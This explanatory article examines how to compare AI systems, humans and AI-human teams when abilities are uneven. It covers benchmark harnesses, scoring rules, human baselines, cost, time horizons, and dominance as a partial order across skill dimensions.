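# Comparing the abilities of AI systems, humans and AI-human teams when no single ranking exists

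## What a comparison of abilities has to specify

Comparing artificial intelligence (AI) with people used to mean comparing one program with one kind of expert, such as a chess engine with a grandmaster. The leading AI models of 2026 prove theorems, write software, read images and operate computers, so people now ask more broadly whether AI is "better than humans" or at "human level". That question has no quick answer, because these systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a profile researchers often call "jagged". AI systems also differ from people in cost, speed and how reliably they repeat a success.

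OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model the company released in September 2026, gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test made up of 544 elementary prompts. One of them shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers correctly across the variants and across repeated runs. The best score was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor of GPT-6 Astra. The top-scoring model therefore made at least one error in about one family in thirteen, on questions that need no expertise.

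That rate does not apply to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Vision is the largest, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. On an older test of basic visual puzzles, adults scored 94.1% and the best model of the time scored 49.7%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* (January 2026). Several generations of models have come out since.

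### Benchmarks and setups

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice quiz that is one of the best-known benchmarks. The strongest model scored 43.9% on it in 2020. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the remaining differences between these models may be noise.

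A benchmark score measures a model together with its setup, meaning the tools, instructions, software and computing budget that the testers give it. The software is often called the "harness". Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the setup can matter. This test is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. The run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000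 against $26,000.

Those two figures come from the best run in each harness, and Astra used a different level of reasoning effort in each. At the same level, the gap is nearly as wide, 62.7% against 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's model through the same plain interface, while the Provider Adapter tests each model with the memory features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. Much of the press, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard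 harness. On the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The other 37 points came from the change of setup.

### Capability and performance

A low score can mean that a system lacks an ability, or that the test kept the ability from showing. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone comparing people with machines has to do the same. In AI testing the more common word is capability, which means what a system or person can do at their best under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the definition because a test-taker's best depends on them, for example on whether a calculator is allowed.

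Firestone takes the method from the study of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tried a test that needs no hands. They found that infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so the earlier failure had come from the test conditions. The method can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee cannot speak English, perhaps because it lacks the right vocal tract, so researchers raised one among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

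For comparisons between machines and people, Firestone proposes three remedies: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or fit the task to each. Image-recognition networks once labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which looked absurd, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Experimenters applied the second remedy by giving people the same kind of list, and people tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict. Other failures remained even when people and machines had the same choices. For example, nine networks of the same general type stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different. Firestone counts this as a real gap for the networks of the time.

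Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily suspect that a language model with a good score lacks competence, but seldom suspect that one with a bad score has it. In one of their examples, people had outperformed language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen reran the comparison and gave the models a few worked examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

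Someone who blames an AI's failure on the test conditions is predicting that the failure will go away when those conditions change. If that prediction isn't tested, any failure can be excused this way. OpenAI tested it in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so that it had to work out the game afresh each time. Human players could remember their earlier thoughts. Once the model could keep its reasoning and a condensed history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that finding, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra point to the same conclusion.

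A test can also give a model too much help. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes testing with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness hand-crafted for the purpose. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Such a harness supplies part of the solution, so the score measures the builders' work as well as the model's ability.

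### The blanks in "better than humans at X"

A full claim that AI is better than humans at something has roughly this form: system S, in setup U, does better than comparator C on task T under scoring rule R, within a given cost and time, and with a given reliability. The comparator is the person, group or system that S is compared with. Everyday claims specify only the task.

A comparison has to specify the task precisely, because the better of two AI systems on one task can be the worse on a related one. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on the mathematics index run by the research group Epoch AI, but scores 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

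The scoring rule can affect a comparison more than most readers would guess. People have solved every ARC-AGI-3 game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public ones. Both can be true because the score depends on how few actions a player takes. The Decoder explained when the benchmark came out in March 2026 that the score for a level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the player's, squared and capped at 1. The baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Someone who finishes every level with 44% more actions than the baseline scores (1/1.44)², or 48%. Comparing "humans: 100%" with "AI: 38%" therefore mixes two rules, completion for the humans and efficiency for the AI. ARC Prize's September analysis of Astra used a different human reference, the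 median player among those who completed the level. Astra took fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels.

Office work shows the same sensitivity. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models work through long projects full of emails, transcripts and data files. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Whether it could do the work depended on whether a nearly complete job was useful. The cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for the cheapest model to over $31 for Fable.

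The choice of comparison group can change a result just as much. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* recounts that GPT-4's bar exam score was first reported as being at the 90th percentile. A re-examination put it at the 69th percentile of everyone who took the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

Time limits matter most when a system is accurate but slow. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If both were stopped after an hour, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score well below 65.7%, because its typical attempt would still be running.

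Two systems with the same average score can differ in reliability. If a system succeeds on a question with probability p at each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. Suppose two systems both average 50%. One always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every question. With five attempts per question, the first system scores 50% whether one success is enough or all five attempts must succeed. The second scores about 97% if one success is enough and about 3% if all five must succeed.

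Real models show milder versions of this. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, put the same questions to more than twenty models in several equivalent wordings. They compared a lenient rule, which required a correct answer to at least one of five wordings, with a strict rule, which required correct answers to all five. Among 118 pairs of models with almost equal averages, 53% swapped places between the two rules. Most of the swaps were small, and only 11 had a gap of more than two points under both rules. In the largest swap, between two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one was 10.0 points ahead on the strict rule and 9.3 points behind on the lenient one. People also slip on easy questions, so a fair comparison of reliability would have to test them repeatedly too.

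### Counting the questions

Take the claim that AI is better than people at working out an unfamiliar puzzle game, and fill four of the blanks with a few reasonable options each:

- **Setup:** the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter.
- **Comparator:** the median first-time player, the second-best of ten first-time players, an experienced puzzle player, or the best player anyone can find.
- **Cost limit for the AI:** $13 a game, which is about what ARC Prize paid its human testers per game attempted, or $1,000.
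- **Time limit for the AI:** ten minutes a game, about the testers' pace, or a day.

That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 questions about one task. A choice between two scoring rules would double the number to 64, and a choice between requiring one success in five attempts and requiring five would double it again to 128.

Answering these questions takes less work than their number suggests. If the four comparators rank in the order given, an AI that beats the best player also beats the others. For each of the eight combinations of setup, cost and time, we then only need to find the highest-ranked comparator the AI beats. Looser limits reduce the work in a similar way. Capability is what a system can do at its best, so a bigger budget cannot lower it, because the system can leave the extra money unspent. Scores on single runs don't always follow this pattern. The most expensive of Astra's six runs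 in the Provider Adapter had the lowest score.

The number of verdicts also grows with the number of parties. An AI alone, a human alone and a team of the two form three pairs, which give 30 verdicts on ten dimensions of ability. In general, n parties compared on d dimensions give d × n(n − 1)/2 verdicts. Without a further rule, the 30 verdicts give a single ranking only if no two dimensions put the parties in conflicting orders.

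### Different questions and different weights

Some disputes last because the two sides have specified the comparison differently. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on "this model" as the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created. ARC Prize, whose benchmark Astra had just nearly completed, declined to call it AGI. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. A system could meet either standard and fail the other, so the two sides might agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether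 the system is AGI.

Other disputes remain after everyone has stated the question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the field's claims, does not contest Astra's score. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but gives more weight to robustness and to open-ended tasks in the real world. He expects many failures on such tasks, and testing can settle that forecast. How much weight to give each ability is a separate question. Suppose a mathematician and a payroll manager agree that a model solves almost every research problem they set it but occasionally misreads a simple picture. The mathematician, who can check each proof, may rank it above any colleague. The payroll manager, who needs every scanned form read correctly, may prefer a careful clerk. More test results of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement.

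## Which humans, at what cost and under what conditions

In chess, the best engines are stronger than humans whether the comparison is with a club player or the best player alive. A serious club player has a rating of about 1500, the best living player about 2840, and the best engines about 3700. A player rated D points below the opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. The best human is about 860 points below the best engine, so the human's expected score is about 0.007 points per game. That number is rough because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, but no reasonable correction would make the best human the stronger player.

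Chess computers and the best human players were more closely matched in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's estimated rating was about 2850, roughly the same as the best human's today. So a claim that a system is better than the best living person can later become false.

In 2017 researchers at Stanford compared CheXNet, a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with four radiologists, and it beat three of them. Fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, so CheXNet was also better than almost all of humanity, but that means little because almost nobody has learned to read an X-ray. The comparison with radiologists is more informative but much less certain. If the four were a random sample of the profession, a 95% confidence interval for the share of radiologists CheXNet would beat runs from about 19% to 99%.

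People who call an AI "human-level" or "superhuman" may be comparing it with an average adult, a typical professional, the best living person, an organisation, or humanity as a whole. The management professor Mollick uses the typical professional in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, where he asks whether Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and answers "almost". His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs.

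On single problems, AI now regularly beats what looks like the hardest comparator, humanity as a whole. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the same model solved two problems in theoretical physics that nobody had solved before. How impressive that is depends on how many people had tried and for how long, since a few specialists working for a month are a weaker comparator than a whole field working for a century.

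The ranking of individuals and groups also depends on the task. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. But a large software company would be better at building an operating system than any single programmer.

### Human baselines

In practice, AI systems are compared with whichever people took the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread faults in the human baselines used to judge AI. Many samples were small or made up of people who were easy to recruit. Humans and models had not always answered the same items, and reports left out the uncertainty.

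Reporting scores without their uncertainty can make a tie look like a win. Suppose ten people average 70% on a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then about 11 points either way, so a model that scores 75% has not clearly beaten the average for the wider group they came from. For tests of chemical and biological abilities, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) would have developers state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how the testers recruited them, and how the human test differed from the AI's.

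ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, has a better-documented human baseline than most benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco, where participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game solved. Each person got one attempt per game. A few made little effort and clicked quickly through the games. ARC Prize's later analysis drew on about 500 members of the public. Its baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed a level, which excludes people who gave up. If 60% of players complete a level, the median completer did better than about 70% of everyone who tried. GPT-6 Astra beat that median completer, which is a stronger result than beating the average tester.

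Testers also have to decide which population the sample should represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It sets the education requirement because real-world work draws on knowledge people usually gain through schooling. Romero and colleagues want the sample to represent the whole world population, including adults who never finished school or have forgotten what they learned there. The same model can score above the average for one of these populations and below the average for the other.

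Romero and colleagues also want to replace the single average with a scale. Each test item gets a level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly and B is a chosen base. With B = 10, an item that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. A model that can answer level 3 items for a given ability can do what about one person in a thousand can do.

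Nobody has tested the whole world population, so p has to be an estimate. The team collected text-only items with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and ICAR, an open collection of cognitive tests. A language model rated how much each item requires of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. Other language models then received an item, its success rate among the people who had taken it and a description of those people. They used this information to estimate the success rate for the whole world population, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health.

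To check the method, the team gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample, which the team already knew. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for reusing the subgroup's rate. On TIMSS, which covers dozens of countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the pattern of easy and hard items less accurate.

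Romero and colleagues expect better models to close this gap. But making estimates for the world population is harder than anything in the check, because each subgroup there was part of the sample whose rate the models had to guess. The world-population levels are therefore informed guesses rather than measurements, and they are probably least reliable for people whom tests rarely reach.

The method did reveal a flaw in the original scales, which assumed a base of 10 for every ability. The best fit was about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material an item contains), about 5 for knowledge, and close to 1 for comprehension. Over three levels, the share of people who succeed therefore falls by a factor of about 33,000 on volume and about 130 on knowledge. On comprehension, items rated as more difficult are barely harder for people. A model's "level 3" on two of these scales would therefore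 represent very different human achievements.

### Human level at any cost, or at human cost

Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, separated two meanings of "human-level AI": a machine that does what a human does at any cost, and a machine that does it for the price of a human. The first could arrive years earlier. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) explains that the any-cost meaning is relevant to how people will react to human-level AI and whether such a system might acquire resources illicitly, while the human-cost meaning is relevant to when AI will replace workers or speed up economic growth.

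In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles on which online crowdworkers averaged about 64%. But it tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at about $3,000 a puzzle, which is about 600 times the $5 or so it would cost to have a person solve one. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% at $0.17 a puzzle, according to test results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On this test, then, AI systems went from beating the average crowdworker at any cost to doing so at less than human cost in under two years.

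The cost of a human also depends on what is counted. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 a game, and notes that most of this was for their time and willingness to take part, and that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost about 0.067 cents a game. The two figures differ by a factor of about 19,000. The fee is the relevant figure for an employer choosing between a person and a machine, but a scientist comparing the efficiency of brains and computers needs the energy figure.

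Cost comparisons between AI models can mislead in similar ways. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113. It also notes that Fable ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while Astra ran at a setting called "xhigh".

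The nine missing tasks probably don't explain Astra's lead. If Fable had scored 100 on all nine, its average would have risen by (100 − s) × 9/122 points, where s is its score on the other 113. That reaches 5.5 points only if s is below about 25. The effort setting is a bigger problem for the cost figure. Both models have the same list price, $8 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $40 per million of output, so much of the twentyfold gap must come from the number of tokens each used. Maximum effort uses many tokens, sometimes for little gain. On another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Mowshowitz finds Fable in the lead at maximum effort and level with its rivals at xhigh.

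### Time limits and time horizons

A time limit can change which party scores higher. Suppose one worker produces a decent solution within an hour and then stops improving it, while another spends the first few hours understanding the problem and then keeps improving their solution for days. The first worker is ahead at a short deadline, but the second overtakes them if the deadline is long enough.

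In 2024, researchers compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven problems in AI research engineering, and found that the ranking depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

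The non-profit METR now uses its RE-Bench as one source of tasks for a broader measure, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates from time to time, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it would complete with a stated probability. Length is how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

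To find the horizon, METR's researchers time experts on more than a hundred software tasks and run each AI agent six times on every task. They then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve is roughly P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon (the human time at which the agent's chance of success is one half) and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(−1/k), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1 and a sixteenth if k is 0.5.

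For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the first estimates of the time horizon were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A programmer who can check the result and try again may care about the 50% horizon, but a manager who wants to hand over work without review needs the 80% horizon, or one at an even higher success rate. On the current set of tasks, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's 50% horizon as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

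Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, scored about 12 hours, and around that length the measure starts to become less reliable. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its updated set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert found no later update as of October, so the series has no values for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

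The experts in METR's human baseline have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project. On the other hand, it averages only successful attempts, which leaves out the experts who got stuck. The tasks are also cleaner than most office work, because a program can score them. When METR's researchers judged the agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

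A 12-hour horizon is longer than the eight hours at which experts overtook the agents of 2024, but it doesn't show that experts no longer overtake current models. The horizon measures which tasks a model can finish, not how a person and a model compare after equal time on a problem that neither has finished. Together, the two results most likely mean that experts still overtake models, but on longer tasks. A direct test would need experts and current models to work on the same open-ended problems for days or weeks.

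### The same test in two setups

On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of setup can decide which model looks better. Mowshowitz quotes November 2026 results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the Provider Adapter, which has extra memory features, and 70.3% in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a best score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, presumably from an adapted setup like Astra's.

Fable's 97.72% is about 27 points higher than Astra's 70.3%, but the memory features alone raise Astra's score by almost 30 points, so the difference in setup could account for the whole gap. When both models have those features, Astra leads by about 2 points. This lead is weak evidence of greater ability, because both models are close to the maximum score and the scoring rule gives no credit for being more efficient than the human baseline. A customer who will use the models with those features has almost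 no reason here to prefer either. Comparing how well the models cope with only their own notes would require a Standard-harness score for both.

The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, but this can still be unfair because the interface can suit one company's models better than another's. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all of a provider's customers, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the testers report settings and costs clearly.

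A purpose-built harness can greatly raise a model's score, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in the summer. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what happened in the game, and used it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, reached 95.35%, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 98.98%. Part of the gain came from rerunning games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and keeping the better result. ARC-AGI-3's human testers had one attempt and no code interpreter or scratch pad. The scores are therefore good evidence of what a model can do with such tools, but poor evidence that the model alone learns new games as efficiently as a person.

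### Speed, copies and quality

Most comparisons with a single person leave out speed and numbers, because people cannot think a hundred times faster or make a thousand copies of themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made both central in *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than other animals.

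Speed varies with the task as much as skill does. Agents write code faster than people, but Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes GPT-6 Astra pausing for seconds before each movement of a robot arm. The model could slice cucumbers and paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, but it was far too slow for most robot work. Pauses do little harm when painting, but a robot that pauses for seconds can't catch a falling glass, however good its plan.

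When an AI system runs as many copies, it can be compared with an organisation as well as with one person. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they produced a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop, with drivers, windows and an installer. If 1,000 subagents worked the whole time, they worked 192,000 hours, which would take one person about 96 years at 2,000 hours a year. The natural comparison is with a software company, but the experiment did not include a human team with the same assignment. It also covered only one project, far short of the breadth in Bostrom's definition.

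Running more copies of an AI system helps most when the work can be divided among them. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or AI calls could share the problems. But when debugging a complex system, each repair reveals the next fault, so extra workers may have to wait.

On a single hard problem, running many copies of an AI system can sometimes make up for the low ability of each copy. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies finds it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. This works for a mathematical proof, because a computer can check which attempts are correct. It works much less well for a business plan, because nobody can quickly tell which of the 1,000 is right. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same ideas, and if they all miss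 the key one, running more copies doesn't help.

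## Being ahead on every dimension

Once two parties have taken the same tests under the same conditions, each has a capability profile, a list with one score for each dimension of ability. Party A dominates party B if A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. In symbols, aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every dimension i and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one, where aᵢ and bᵢ are their scores on dimension i. A then has the higher weighted average whenever every dimension has a positive weight, so A is better regardless of which abilities matter most.

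Suppose an AI model and two people, Ruth and Omar, get scores from 0 to 10 on mathematics, writing and reading pictures. Ruth scores 5, 7 and 9, Omar scores 4, 7 and 8, and the model scores 9, 8 and 3. Ruth dominates Omar because she ties with him on writing and beats him on the other two skills. The model beats both people at mathematics and writing but loses to both at reading pictures. It is therefore incomparable with each of them, meaning that neither dominates the other.

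Dominance is a partial order, which means that it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked, or incomparable. Ancestry works the same way. Your grandmother is an ancestor of your mother, and your mother is an ancestor of you, so your grandmother is your ancestor too, but neither of two cousins is an ancestor of the other. Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If they were the same, Ruth and Omar would both be as good as the model, and therefore as good as each other, yet Ruth dominates Omar. Incomparable parties can also differ greatly in ability. A system that is far ahead of its rival on 99 skills and slightly behind on one is still incomparable with it.

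Researchers who compare algorithms run into the same problem. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that one algorithm can be better on one metric and worse on another, and that methods that force all algorithms into a single ranking cannot represent this. According to the survey *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), ranking by only one criterion, such as accuracy, discards information about the trade-offs.

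### How often one party dominates another

Suppose two random people are compared on d skills that vary independently, so that being good at one skill makes a person no more or less likely to be good at another. Leaving ties aside, the first person has a 1/2 chance of being ahead on any given skill and a (1/2)^d chance of being ahead on all d skills. The second person has the same chance. The chance that either person is ahead on every skill is therefore 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1 − d), which is 1/4 for three skills and 1/512 for ten.

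Dominance is still common in a large population. With ten independent skills and 8 billion people, the average person would dominate about 8 million others. Each extra skill halves that number, and Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, worked out when dominance disappears. Among n random profiles there are about n² ordered pairs, and with d skills the first profile dominates the second in 1/2^d of them on average. The expected number of pairs with dominance falls to about one when d = 2 × log₂(n), which is about 66 skills for 8 billion people. With 76 independent skills, the chance that anyone on Earth dominates anyone else is less than 1 in 1,000.

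Either an AI system or a person may be much stronger overall, since they are not random draws from the same population. If the stronger party is ahead on each skill with probability p, and the skills are independent, it is ahead on all d skills with probability p^d. If p is 90%, the stronger party is ahead on every skill about 35% of the time with ten skills, but only about 0.5% of the time with fifty.

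Human skills, however, are correlated. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) explains that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others. It cites the psychologist John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 studies, which found positive correlations throughout and a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences between people. Someone who is ahead on the first few skills is therefore more likely to be ahead on the rest, so dominance is more common than it would be if skills were independent.

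How much more common depends on the strength of the correlation. Suppose that each skill follows a normal distribution and that every pair of skills has the same correlation r. The first person's leads over the second on the d skills are then also normal with correlation r, and dominance requires all of them to be positive. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give the probability as the average of Φ(Z√(r/(1 − r)))^d, where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. Doubling it gives the chance that either person dominates the other:

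| Correlation between skills | Three skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 18% |

The last row has a short proof. With a correlation of 0.5, the leads behave like the differences Wᵢ − W₀, where W₀ to W_d are independent draws from the same normal distribution. All the leads are positive when W₀ is the smallest of the d + 1 draws, which happens with probability 1/(d + 1). For ten skills, each person therefore has a 1/11 chance of being ahead on all of them, and the chance that one of the two is ahead on all ten is 2/11, or 18%.

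Correlations between single cognitive tests usually fall in the middle rows. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, an analysis of a large British health study, reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.405. *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* reports correlations among ten tests taken by healthy older people, nearly all of them below 0.35. With correlations this size, neither person is ahead on all ten tests in roughly nine out of ten pairs of people.

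These correlations describe differences among people, so they are a poor guide to comparing a person with an AI. Someone who can prove research-level theorems can almost certainly read a neon sign, but it isn't safe to assume the same of an AI model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI capabilities are hard to assess with a single metric because they are uneven. How strongly abilities correlate among AI models has to be measured.

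### Which dimensions, and how finely divided

Whether one party dominates another also depends on how finely the list divides ability. Suppose A averages 8 on mathematics and B averages 7, and they tie on everything else, so A dominates B. If we split mathematics into algebra and geometry, A might score 10 in algebra and 6 in geometry, while B scores 6 and 8. A is behind at geometry, so it no longer dominates B.

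Splitting a dimension such as mathematics into algebra and geometry can end A's dominance over B but can't create it, provided that the overall score goes up whenever the score on one part does. If A is at least as good as B at both algebra and geometry, A is also at least as good at mathematics. So if A dominates B on the finer list of dimensions, A also dominates B on the coarser one.

If dimensions are split finely enough, almost no one dominates anyone else. Nearly everyone knows something that nobody else does, such as what they were thinking this morning, and if the list has an entry for that, nobody can dominate them. The claim that an AI is better than people "at everything" therefore needs a stated list of dimensions, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the list gets longer. The same is true of the claim that people are better at everything, which has been false since pocket calculators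 surpassed them at arithmetic.

### The slowest skill sets the date

One common meaning of "human-level AI" is a machine at least as good as a human at every skill. AI Impacts quotes an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as saying that, in practice, the first machine to meet this definition will be much better than a human at many of those skills, so it may seem "very super-human".

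For example, an AI system might have three skills that start at 1, 1/4 and 1/32 of the human level and double every year. A skill that starts at s reaches the human level after log₂(1/s) years, so the three reach it at years 0, 2 and 5. If the system counts as human-level only when every skill has reached that level, it qualifies at year 5, when its skills are at 32, 8 and 1 times the human level.

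In this example, the machine is never even roughly equal to the human on every skill at once, because their profiles never have the same shape. At year 0 the human dominates, being level on the first skill and ahead on the others. At year 5 the machine dominates, being level on the third skill and ahead on the others. In between, they are incomparable.

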